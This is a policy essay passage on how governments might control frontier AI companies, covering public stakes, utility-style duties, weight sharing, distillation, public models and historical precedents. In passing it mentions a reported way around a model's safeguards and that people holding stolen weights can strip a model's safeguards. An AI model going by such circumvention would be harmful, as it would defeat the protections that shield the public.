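Timing would be contentious too. Britain's electricity shareholders complained in 1947 that the threat of nationalization had held down the prices used to set their compensation. American courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking, but they would struggle to separate those changes from the effects of ordinary regulation. An export ban like the one in June could make a company much less valuable without being a taking. Officials could therefore restrict a company first and buy it cheaply later, or shareholders could accuse them of doing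 so.

If the government waited for a company to fail, it would pay less to acquire it but would still have to pay. After Conrail took over the bankrupt Penn Central's railroad lines, the government eventually paid about $2.1 billion to settle the claims over their value. A failed AI laboratory would also have long-term computing contracts, and its creditors would have claims on whatever the government acquired.

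### What a state would do with its shares

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products will work, and that people find out through competition, as many companies try and fail. A government that owned some of those companies would have reasons to protect them from newcomers. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators come to identify the public interest with the companies they oversee. Kahn later ran the federal agency that controlled airline routes and fares, and helped Congress abolish it.

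Kahn was writing about regulated private companies, so his observation counts against utility regulation as much as public ownership. Thierer's example of U.S. Steel is more relevant. The government holds a special share in the company and used it to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials could use similar influence to change what an AI model tells people about politics. Thierer notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage. That example also weakens Thierer's case against ownership in particular, since the commission owns no part of the broadcasters.

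Schneier and Nathan Sanders, however, argue in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to regulate them weakly. Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, which they believe has made the country slower to act on climate change. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) likewise argues that even a small stake would give Washington a reason to help a company grow, since 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion.

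This incentive grows with the size of the stake. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it has long had a financial interest in higher profits. A 5% stake would add modestly to that interest, but a 50% stake would nearly triple it. If a safety rule lowered AI companies' value by 1%, Sanders's fund would lose $70 billion on paper. Each American's yearly payment would fall by only about $10, but politicians could expect complaints because everybody receives the check.

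Sanders's bill would address part of this concern by keeping his commission separate from the agencies that regulate AI and banning the use of the fund for bailouts. Still, the president would nominate the commissioners, and Somin asks progressives whether they would want Trump to have that influence.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would instead tax AI companies and build public models to compete with them. Switzerland has built such a model, Apertus, which public researchers trained on licensed data. Its developers disclose far more about their methods than commercial developers do, but Apertus is much less capable than commercial models, so it puts little competitive pressure on them yet. Schneier and Sanders later proposed nationalizing failed laboratories, which would remove private shareholders but leave the government supervising its own models, as the Atomic Energy Commission supervised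 its own factories.

Wilkins and Tucker defend public equity on democratic grounds. They criticize the Trump administration for making its deals with almost no public debate, but they also object to critics who treat any public shareholding as socialism. They note that governments own parts of Volkswagen and Renault, and argue that such stakes have helped keep jobs from moving abroad. They point out that the federal stake in Intel is now worth five times what the government paid.

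Intel's share price shows that the government made a profitable investment, but not that the public has a say in how Intel is run. Volkswagen is a better test of public control because the German state of Lower Saxony has two seats on its supervisory board and 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions. The state had these powers when Volkswagen was cheating on diesel emissions tests, a fraud that American regulators with no stake in the company exposed in 2015.

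## Frontier AI: proposals for utility duties and compulsory sharing

American regulators let railroads and electric companies keep their property but made them serve everyone and limited their prices. Several writers want to treat AI companies similarly, or make them share technology with competitors. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's prediction that intelligence will become "a utility like electricity or water."

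Sitaraman, a law professor, writes that lawmakers never had a strict test for what counts as a utility. Utilities usually sell services that many other businesses depend on, in markets where competition works badly. Some parts of the AI industry fit this description much better than others.

### Four layers of the industry

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: applications, models, cloud computing and chips. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the application passes it to a GPT model, which runs in a cloud company's data center on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

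| Layer | Concentration they found | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 80–95% of the market for AI processors, and TSMC had 58.5% of contract chipmaking | Require equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | Amazon had over 30%, Microsoft about 20%, and Google came third | Separate it from the layers above, require equal public prices, create a public provider |
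| Models | Only one or a few were likely to survive for each type of use | Require equal access for application developers, and some sharing of data |
| Applications | Many companies, dependent on the layers below | Protect them mainly through rules on those layers |

Cloud computing is concentrated partly because data centers are expensive and customers find it hard to leave. They may have to rewrite their software and pay a fee to move their data out. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. For AI models, Narechania and Sitaraman point to the cost of training and to a feedback loop in which the most popular product collects the most user data, improves faster, and attracts more users.

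Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about companies that compete with their own customers. Amazon, for example, supplies computing to Anthropic and has released its own model, Ergo. If computing ran short, Amazon could serve Ergo first. An equal-treatment rule would forbid this, but regulators would have to detect violations. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to keep cloud companies out of the model business, though they would accept a cloud company designing its own chips.

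In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, objects to comparing such a separation with the law that kept railroads out of the coal business. Lockwood points out that coal and railroads were each useful to many other industries, whereas an AI data center is useless without chips and the chips are useless without a model. This dependence makes separation more disruptive, but it also gives a cloud company more power over a model developer that cannot operate without it.

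### Competition in 2026

Most of Narechania and Sitaraman's market figures date from 2021 to 2023, and the model layer has since proved more competitive than they expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models, and anyone can download the weights of models that are nearly as good. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

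Narechania and Sitaraman warned that open models might quickly fall behind. That hasn't happened so far, but their warning that open models depend on large companies still applies. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note reports that Meta will stop releasing its Llama models openly, and that Alibaba withdrew free access to its Qwen coding program in April. Users also need chips to run an open model, so a cloud company can profit from giving one away.

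Most of the profits in AI are in chips. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, Xinhua reported in November, a margin of about 56%. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. OpenAI may still have market power, since a company can lose money by spending heavily to gain more of it. But high prices are easier to find at Nvidia, which sells goods, and utility law has usually not applied to goods.

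### Anthropic's refusals to serve Windsurf and OpenAI

Two disputes from 2025 show what common-carrier duties would change. Windsurf sold a coding program that ran on several companies' models and competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. In June, soon after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

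Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and added that computing was scarce. Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company would get full access to the latest Claude models. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reported that direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, was back by July 23. The quick reversal suggests that scarce computing was the lesser reason for restricting access.

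If Anthropic had been a common carrier, it would have had to sell to Windsurf on the same terms as to similar customers, regardless of who owned Windsurf. It could not have refused Windsurf completely, even during a real shortage. When railroads ran short of coal cars, regulators made them divide the cars fairly among the mines, and the Supreme Court upheld such an order in 1910. By the same logic, Anthropic would have had to divide its limited capacity fairly between Claude Code and Windsurf.

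Windsurf had more alternatives than a farmer served by only one railroad. It offered customers Google's Gemini at a discount, and customers could still connect their own Claude accounts. Chen (2026) suggests in *Access to Generative AI* that access to a technology tends to become a right once people cannot take part in society without it. A duty to serve is easier to justify then than when a customer can switch to a competitor of similar quality.

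Price differences may matter more than refusals of service. Tan and colleagues report that using the best models through an independent coding program costs several times more than subscribing to the developer's own program. Common-carrier rules would require the developer to justify or close that gap.

OpenAI's case is harder. Anthropic cut off its access on August 1, 2025, after learning that OpenAI engineers had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI said it had only done standard benchmarking (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not confirm that OpenAI would qualify (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*).

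A ban on building competitors treats every customer alike, so it does not obviously break an equal-treatment rule. But Bell also barred every customer from attaching other companies' equipment to its network, and the Federal Communications Commission struck down that rule in 1968. An AI regulator would have to decide whether Anthropic's ban was a reasonable way to protect its work or just a way to avoid competition. The 1887 railroad law would have helped Windsurf more than OpenAI, because it protected customers but did not make railroads share their tracks with rivals.

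### Refusing dangerous users

Common carriers have always been able to refuse some business; a railroad, for example, did not have to accept badly packed explosives. But a railroad could inspect a crate, whereas an AI company often has to guess what a customer intends. A bank's security team and a thief might both ask Larkfield's model, in the same words, to find flaws in the bank's software.

A duty to serve could allow for this by making Larkfield write down its safety rules and apply them to everyone, including its own products. For example, the rules could require proof that a customer has permission to test a system. The regulator would then have to check that Larkfield was not using safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. But detailed public rules would also help attackers work out how to pass the checks.

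Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments could make cloud or model companies liable for harmful uses, or require users to have licenses. They acknowledge that such rules could make it harder for new companies to enter the market. The rules could also conflict with equal access, because a company that is liable for its customers' crimes has a strong reason to turn away anyone it distrusts.

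A duty to serve also moves decisions about acceptable use from the owner to lawmakers. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" was much like a common-carrier duty owed to a single customer. As a common carrier, Anthropic would have found it harder to refuse surveillance work that was legal but it considered wrong.

### Rate regulation when models age quickly

The formula for electricity prices is hard to apply to AI because it includes depreciation. A power line can last 40 years, but a frontier model may lose most of its value within months. In the Larkfield example, the company has a $10 billion model, $4 billion in yearly costs and a billion hours of sales at $7 each. With an 8% return, its maximum price in the first year depends almost entirely on how long regulators expect the model to last.

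| Expected life of the model | Yearly depreciation | Return on capital | Maximum price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | $0.25 billion | $0.8 billion | $5.05 |
| 10 years | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | $5.80 |
| 4 years | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $7.30 |
| 2 years | $5 billion | $0.8 billion | $9.80 |

If the model lasts less than about four and a half years, the cap is above the price Larkfield already charges, so it has no effect. Larkfield would not be making a monopoly profit either. It has $3 billion a year left after operating costs, so a model that lasted two years would recover only $6 billion of the $10 billion it cost.

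Failed models also make it harder to regulate returns. Suppose half of all $10 billion training runs produce nothing useful, and the rest pay off after a year. For investors to earn 8% on average, each success must bring in $21.6 billion. A regulator who looked only at the successful model would see a 116% return and probably want to cut it. To meet the *Hope* standard, regulators would have to allow the high return or charge customers for the failures too, in which case investors could no longer say they had borne the risk.

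The Averch–Johnson effect could also lead AI companies to buy data centers even when renting was cheaper, because they would earn a return only on the ones they owned. Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its November securities filing.

Narechania and Sitaraman include price-setting among the available tools but do not propose a formula for pricing AI models. Price-setting is a poor fit for models while several companies compete and lose money. Cloud computing would be easier to regulate this way because data center buildings and power connections last for decades, although the chips do not.

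### What a company could be made to share

Patents are the easiest thing to license but probably the least useful to competitors, because AI developers rely mainly on secrecy. A patent-licensing order like the Bell decree would make few important methods available. Competitors would gain more from access to data, training methods and weights.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose sharing the benefits of data through *federated learning*. For example, two hospitals could each train a copy of the same model on their own patients' records and send only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which would combine them into an improved version for both. If competing AI companies had to do this, the largest could not keep all the benefit of its users' data. Narechania and Sitaraman would also have companies share techniques for removing duplicates and personal information from training data.

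Data sharing has a recent precedent. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data, after ruling that it had illegally monopolized online search. The federated-learning rule, however, would apply to companies that had broken no law.

Weights would give a competitor a finished model, which is far more. Tan and colleagues suggest that governments could require private companies to make commitments on openness, but do not say that companies must publish their best models. They also point out that weights alone are not enough, because users need computing power to run them and researchers need the training data to understand them.

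In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering restrictions on open-weight models, the opposite of compulsory sharing, and Nvidia organized an open letter defending the models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed after initially staying out, but Anthropic, which has never released a model's weights, did not.

The security objection to sharing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company can block a customer who misuses its online service, but someone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it privately. Licensing the weights to a few approved competitors, as Bell licensed its patents, would be safer than publishing them, but each copy is another that spies could steal.

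Secrecy may only delay the spread of a model's abilities, since open models catch up anyway. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A six-month delay is still valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws before attackers can find them with the same tools. The objection is therefore strong for a new model with dangerous abilities, but weak once open models have matched it.

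### Distillation

Competitors can also learn from a model without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a company sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The original model's owner collects its normal price for answering the questions but nothing extra for helping to create a competitor.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale," The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, according to Reuters, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Writers have made a similar complaint about the American companies' own training data.

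Distillation works almost like a compulsory license, except that no government has granted it. In one respect it gives the copier more than the confiscated German patents gave American chemical firms, which could read the patents but often could not make the products. A distilled model can reproduce some of the original's skill even if the copier does not know how the developer achieved it. However, the copier does not learn how to build the next model and may have to distill again.

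Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason they had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The answer affects the case for utility regulation. If open models keep up mainly by copying, a successful crackdown would leave American companies with less competition and more power over prices. A strict duty to serve would make a crackdown harder, because the companies would need a regulator's permission to block customers they suspected of copying.

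### A public provider

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the government to build its own data centers, train its own models, and hire the experts to run them. They also want utility-style rules for private companies. They argue that a government with its own AI would be better at judging what contractors offer and would not depend on a few powerful suppliers. The federal program for researchers, the National AI Research Resource, is small and relies partly on private companies.

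Lockwood thinks the plan fails mainly because of hiring. To compete with AI companies, the government would have to pay some employees more than the president earns, and many experts still would not want to work in a slow bureaucracy. He adds that training frontier models would be extremely expensive and that costly chips could sit idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. He prefers partnerships like those behind the Energy Department's supercomputers, where contractors run the laboratories and private companies build the machines.

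His point about staff is persuasive, and the history of the atomic laboratories supports it. He was less convincing when he doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold an important product from the government over a political disagreement. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, whoever was right, was close to what Sitaraman and Pascal had warned about.

Public models already exist, though none is at the frontier. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility offers free access to Switzerland's Apertus, using computing from donors in several countries. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of chip time on four public supercomputers. At $3 an hour, that would be worth about $30 million, a tiny amount by the standards of frontier AI. Tan and colleagues support the project but call the quality of its models "unremarkable" so far.

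Public projects have done better where they did not compete directly with the largest companies. Sweden's GPT-SW3 was a response to ChatGPT's poor performance in Scandinavian languages. LAION, a nonprofit that trained models on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy, produced an audio model that people were downloading 14 million times a month in January 2026. Tan and colleagues also report that European countries spread their computing over so many national projects that none had enough to build a frontier model.

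The Tennessee Valley Authority could put pressure on private companies' prices because electricity from a public dam is the same as electricity from a private plant. AI models differ in quality, so weaker public models like Apertus can compete only for simple tasks. Computing time is much closer to electricity in being interchangeable, which favors Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal for a public cloud. It could rent chips to universities and new companies without having to build the best model, though it would still have to buy most of those chips from Nvidia.

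## What the precedents have in common and where AI differs

The table compares railroads, electricity, radio, patents and atomic energy on the same five questions. It lists only the most important controls for each.

| Case | What the state took | What owners kept | What the state paid | What followed | What the state later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Say over customers and prices; all operations, 1917–20 | Title and stock | Nothing for regulation; prewar average income during federal operation | Equal service, but disputed effects on investment; a wartime loss of about $1.1 billion | Federal operation in 1920, most price control in 1980 |
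| Electricity | In America, say over customers and prices; in Britain, the whole business | In America, title, management and a local monopoly; in Britain, nothing | In America, nothing; in Britain, £342 million in government stock | In America, secure but often excessive returns; in Britain, political control of prices | American generation monopolies in many states; British public ownership from 1990 |
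| Radio | Any claim to own a frequency | Equipment, profits and temporary licenses | Nothing | Less interference, fewer small stations, political pressure on broadcasters | Free licenses, partly replaced by auctions from 1994 |
| Patents | The right to refuse a license | Unpublished know-how and usually the patent | From reasonable compensation to nothing | More invention by other companies, often after a delay | Little, since most of the patents simply expired |
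| Atomic energy | Fissionable material, weapons patents, the right to build power reactors | Ore in the ground and ordinary uses of patents | Just compensation, including $700,000 for all patent claims | A secretive agency that regulated itself | Ban on private reactors in 1954, on private fuel in 1964 |

### Patterns and their exceptions

In most of these cases the state took particular rights and left the property with its owners. The main exceptions are British electricity, the German chemical patents and American fissionable material. The last two grew out of world wars, while Britain bought its electricity industry after electing a party that favored public ownership.

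Owners usually received money if they lost title or possession, but not if they lost only some freedom over prices, customers or frequencies. The clearest exception is the German companies, which lost their American patents and got none of the license fees. Payment could also fall far short of what owners asked for. In September 1918 the War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson during a labor dispute and limited its profit to one dollar. The company later received 30% of what it claimed, according to Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917-2009*.

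Regulation often protected owners from competitors, and that protection could be worth more to them than a payment. Electric companies and large radio stations benefited especially. The Tennessee Valley Authority, by contrast, was a competitor that private power companies could not match.

Wartime controls usually ended within a few years, but peacetime regulation could last for generations. The government took over the telephone and telegraph networks in July 1918 and returned them in 1919. Hanna reports that it seized the railroads during the Second World War to prevent a strike and held them for only 19 days. The Interstate Commerce Commission limited railroad rates from 1906 until Congress freed most of them in 1980. Owners who kept title to their businesses during a war had good reason to press the government to return them. The atomic monopoly lasted longer than most wartime controls,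 perhaps partly because no private owner was waiting to get the plants back.

### A physical bottleneck

Officials could enforce most of these controls because they could find and count the things they controlled, such as freight cars, transmitters or uranium. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective controls have mostly focused on physical assets. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Treaties and alliances also helped, but they would have been much harder to enforce if a bomb needed no rare material.

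AI has a similar bottleneck in its chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that each of the civilian goods on the international list of nuclear-related exports had between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three. Governments could therefore let companies accumulate advanced chips only if they followed safety rules. Belfield acknowledged that this would work less well if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power or to spread the training over many small sites.

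The weights are a harder problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 13 minutes. The theft would also be harder to discover than that of uranium. Inspectors knew that uranium was missing from the plant in Apollo because they could compare what was there with what should have been. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage to find.

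Encryption shows what can happen when there is no physical bottleneck. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) feared that strong encryption would spread abroad and make spying harder. Vermeer writes that the agency tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research and warned that an academic symposium would break arms-export rules. After a public backlash, the agency negotiated with universities and won some acceptance of security reviews. For the next two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strongest ones.

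U.S. export controls probably slowed the spread of encryption, but determined foreign users obtained it anyway, and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Companies also built weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards, which left security flaws that were discovered as late as 2015 and 2023. Legislation and free-speech lawsuits weakened the controls, and the government dropped most of them within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticized them.

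AI is harder to control than uranium but easier to control than encryption. An encryption program ran on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs expensive chips even after someone has stolen it. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains frontier models and who offers them to millions of users. It is much less useful against a small group that already has a copy and needs to run it only occasionally.

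### Assets that cannot leave and rules that age

A railroad could not move its track to a friendlier state, and Samuel Insull could not use his wires outside Chicago. This immobility gave regulators power over owners, who mainly needed assurance that the government would let them earn a fair return. Data centers are almost as hard to move, because they depend on land, buildings and large power connections. But an AI company that rents its computing can send its model weights to a data center in another country, unless export law forbids it.

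Governments therefore have more control over the companies that own data centers than over the developers who rent them. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud division reportedly told officials about a possible way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators. Amazon would have conflicting interests in that role, since it has invested in Anthropic and also sells a competing model.

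Slow technical change also made regulation easier. In 1929 the Supreme Court was still deciding how to value a small railroad's property to calculate its excess profits for 1923. The delay was tolerable because trains still ran on the track that was there in 1923. An AI model would be out of use by the time a regulator had spent six years deciding its fair price.

Vermeer describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge identified in 1980. A new technology is easy to redesign, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is expensive. Radio regulators made a mistake of this kind when they kept the broadcast band narrow in the 1920s.

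Rules about procedure should stay useful longer than rules about prices or designs. A requirement to test each new model for hacking ability can apply to future models, provided officials keep the tests up to date. In 2026, however, the American controls that kept pace with AI did so partly by avoiding public procedure. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect within hours, with no published test and no hearing. Fast technical change makes such shortcuts tempting, and a legislature that wants to prevent them has to set up a quick but fair procedure before an emergency.

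### Whether a seized laboratory would keep its lead

A government can take over a company's computers and weights, but it cannot force researchers to stay or to work hard. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, argues that the state could therefore end up owning a laboratory that had lost its lead. Much of a laboratory's success depends on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgment that people use but have not written down. The most valuable researchers are often already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

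To show how this might happen, jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without some of its ethical restrictions:

1. Staff deliver the new version, but they work more slowly and cautiously than before.
2. A few senior researchers leave, and the company has to reorganize their teams.
3. Investors worry about further interference, so the company struggles to raise money for the computing it has promised to buy.
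4. The government guarantees those debts in return for seats on the board and stricter security rules.
5. The rules slow the work further, customers leave, and a competitor takes the lead.

This is a thought experiment, but some history supports it. Winthrop had Bayer's patents and machinery but still needed Bayer's help to make the drugs. More recently, Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars to leave other laboratories, and by early 2026 it had still not caught up with the leaders, according to jhallard. However, Meta hired people one at a time, while a government that took over a whole laboratory and treated its staff well would start with a working team.

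Other seizures went better. During the Second World War the government took large stakes in 17 American subsidiaries of foreign companies, mostly German ones. It replaced most of the board at many of them and the president at five. Hanna writes that the companies generally did well by ordinary financial measures over a median of seven years in public ownership. Wartime demand probably helped, and their employees had little reason to object to the new owner. Railroad workers got higher wages from the government in 1918. AI researchers who had joined a company because of its principles might react very differently.

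The events of 2026 test only the beginning of jhallard's scenario. Despite the Pentagon's blacklisting and the export controls, Anthropic was still among the leaders in December and its revenue had grown sharply, so government pressure does not by itself start the decline that jhallard describes. But nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model, the step that sets off the departures in the scenario.

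jhallard also points out that automation could undermine the whole argument. A laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one where 15 executives supervise mostly automated research would be much easier to control, because governments know how to put pressure on executives. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. It may take much longer to replace the judgment of the best researchers, so nobody can say when this protection will disappear.

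The risk of losing staff is mainly an objection to a government takeover of a laboratory. Requiring every model to pass a safety test leaves the same people in charge of the same work, and the requirement applies equally to any American competitor they might join.

### A close foreign rival

No foreign railroad could carry Kansas grain to Chicago, so Congress could regulate American railroads without worrying that they would lose business to another country. AI is different because, by Raschka's estimate, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed models. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic test.

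A short calculation shows how much a control could cost. Suppose Larkfield is three months ahead of a foreign competitor and regulation slows its progress by some fraction. If the competitor keeps its old pace, then:

months until the lead disappears = 3 ÷ fraction by which Larkfield slows

| How much regulation slows Larkfield | Months until the lead disappears |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 10% | 30 |
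| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 6 |

A few weeks of testing before each release may barely slow research. Federal operation for 26 months, as happened with the railroads, could easily use up the lead if the laboratory worked at three-quarters of its old speed. The calculation also assumes that the competitor does not depend on Larkfield. If the competitor relies partly on distilling Larkfield's models, slowing Larkfield will slow the competitor too.

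Controls can also drive away customers. The Cairo Review argues that the June restrictions made Chinese open models more attractive to foreign governments and businesses, because Washington cannot switch them off. American encryption companies lost sales in a similar way.

Yet rivalry is also one of the main reasons states want control. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a US government project to race to develop advanced AI and dominate it globally. They warn that the project would depend on the US keeping its lead and could provoke a war. They prefer an international agreement that would let governments halt dangerous development everywhere.

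In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same work argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two countries could destroy each other. If that is right, an agreement on AI may be hardest to reach while one country still thinks it can win.

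### From investment to control

In these cases, American law usually treated private investment as a reason to pay owners or allow them a fair return, but seldom as a reason to leave them in control. The *Oak Leaves* radio ruling was an exception, and Congress overrode its reasoning within weeks.

This record shows what the law allowed, but not what investors or inventors deserved. When the Supreme Court upheld price controls on grain elevators and gas companies, it ruled that legislators had the power to impose them, without deciding whether the owners had a moral claim to set their own prices. The payments are also a poor guide to what people deserved, because they closely followed politics and bargaining power. Railroad shareholders got an income based on unusually good years, while the owners of two Chicago radio stations that had to close got nothing. Enrico Fermi's group settled for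 a third of what the government had once agreed to pay.

The case for control also depends on who is claiming it. The people who finance a technology often didn't invent it, and it also draws on the work of many others. The belief that creators should control their creations is a reason to favor AI researchers over shareholders, while the belief that taking risks should earn control is a reason to favor shareholders. But anyone who holds the second belief would also have to consider people outside the company, because a model that helped someone spread a disease would harm people who had never invested in it or shared in its profits.

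Who paid for a model may well affect who should get the profits, but it has very little bearing on whether the model is safe to release. Suppose Larkfield and a second company have each trained a model that can design dangerous viruses. Larkfield's investors risked their savings, while the second company's founder won the money in a lottery. The public faces the same danger from both models, so the case for restricting their release is equally strong. If both models could only write poetry, there would be little reason to restrict either one.

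Owners' defenders also make a more practical argument, which does not depend on what owners deserve. They say people will stop investing if the state can take control of whatever succeeds. The cases only partly support this. Electric companies raised enormous sums for a century under price control because investors trusted regulators to allow a reasonable return. Railroads had much more trouble in the years before 1917, when regulators held their rates down. Investors seem willing to give up much of their control if they can rely on being paid. It is less clear that this would hold for AI, where investors accept a high risk of failure in the hope of very large profits.

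The atomic program is a poor precedent for taking control away from private investors, because taxpayers had paid for almost all of it. In 1946 control went to the government, which had provided the money, and defenders of private AI companies also think that whoever funds a technology should control it. But the 1946 law also covered material and discoveries that private researchers had paid for themselves, and after 1954 companies still needed a license to run their own reactors. These rules depended on the danger of the technology, regardless of who had financed it, and they are the part of atomic history most relevant to AI.

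Some writers reply that the public helped pay for AI too. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that government agencies and public universities funded much of the early research. That funding may support a claim to some of the profits, but the claim is much weaker than the government's claim to the atomic plants. The early grants mostly paid for ideas that researchers published for anyone to use, while private investors paid for the models. The government also funded the early internet but chose to give up control of it.

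### When the government holds the power

When a company loses control of a technology, that power passes to someone else. Barnett and Scher compare the risks of a national AI project with those of lightly regulated private development. They judge that a national project would reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists, because fewer people would have access to the technology, but increase the danger of war and of a harmful regime becoming permanent. They also list a seizure of power by the project's own leaders among the ways it could fail. Their comparison is a matter of opinion, since no country has tried such a project.

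The precedents include milder warnings about government power. The Atomic Energy Commission contaminated its own sites largely in secret, and President Nixon talked about using television licenses against a newspaper that was investigating him. In 2026 a federal court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views.

An AI system could also do work that governments have always needed people to do. About two million people worked for the railroads when President Wilson took control of them, and a strike could have stopped the trains. A government with very capable AI would need fewer officials, analysts and soldiers. Automation would also make a laboratory easier to take over, but the takeover would be more dangerous because fewer people could refuse an improper order.

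State power can also correct private abuses. In August 1944, white transit workers in Philadelphia went on strike to stop Black employees from becoming vehicle operators. President Roosevelt had the Army take over the privately owned system. Troops, arrests and the threat of dismissal ended the strike. The training of Black operators resumed, and the company got its property back within two weeks (Hanna).

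The cases offer several checks on a government that takes control, none of them fully reliable:

- **A law passed in advance.** Wilson had one for the railroads, while Truman had none for the steel mills. But a legislature can also grant too much power during an emergency.
- **A deadline.** The one for returning the railroads never took effect, because it depended on a treaty that the Senate did not ratify.
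- **Payment.** Marginal Revolution's *The history of American corporate nationalization* (2025) argues that the Fifth Amendment discourages nationalization by making it very expensive. This check is much weaker when the government runs a company temporarily or only regulates it.
- **Courts.** They can be too slow. The retailer Montgomery Ward challenged its wartime seizure, but by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government had returned the property and the justices dismissed it.
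- **Separate agencies.** Congress eventually separated nuclear safety from nuclear promotion, but this did not by itself make the new regulator strict.

The export controls of June 2026 lacked several of these checks. They had no deadline, and they ended before any court had ruled on them. Their short duration limited the harm to Anthropic but left unresolved whether the government had acted lawfully.

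### What famous takeovers hide

A list of famous takeovers can make state control look more common and more successful than it was. Suppose 40 new technologies worry the authorities, who take over 10 and leave 30 alone. Six of the 10 turn out well, as do 20 of the 30. A historian who studies only the takeovers would find a 60% success rate and miss that the technologies left alone succeeded 67% of the time. Even comparing both groups could mislead, because governments tend to step in when a technology is already causing trouble.

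Grogan argues that governments have brought every technology that greatly affects state power under their authority, at least for national security purposes, and that AI will follow. He counts the internet because the government runs its own classified networks, and encryption because the government once restricted it, though most of both ended up outside government control. By this standard, almost any technology an army uses would count.

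The commercial internet is the most important case missing from the table. The Defense Department paid for the early research, and in the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran the main American network. The foundation encouraged regional networks to find commercial customers, stopped funding its own network in 1995, and left the infrastructure to private companies. Engineers from companies and universities continued to set the technical standards in open discussions. They once refused an American government request to change the standards to make messages easier for officials to intercept.

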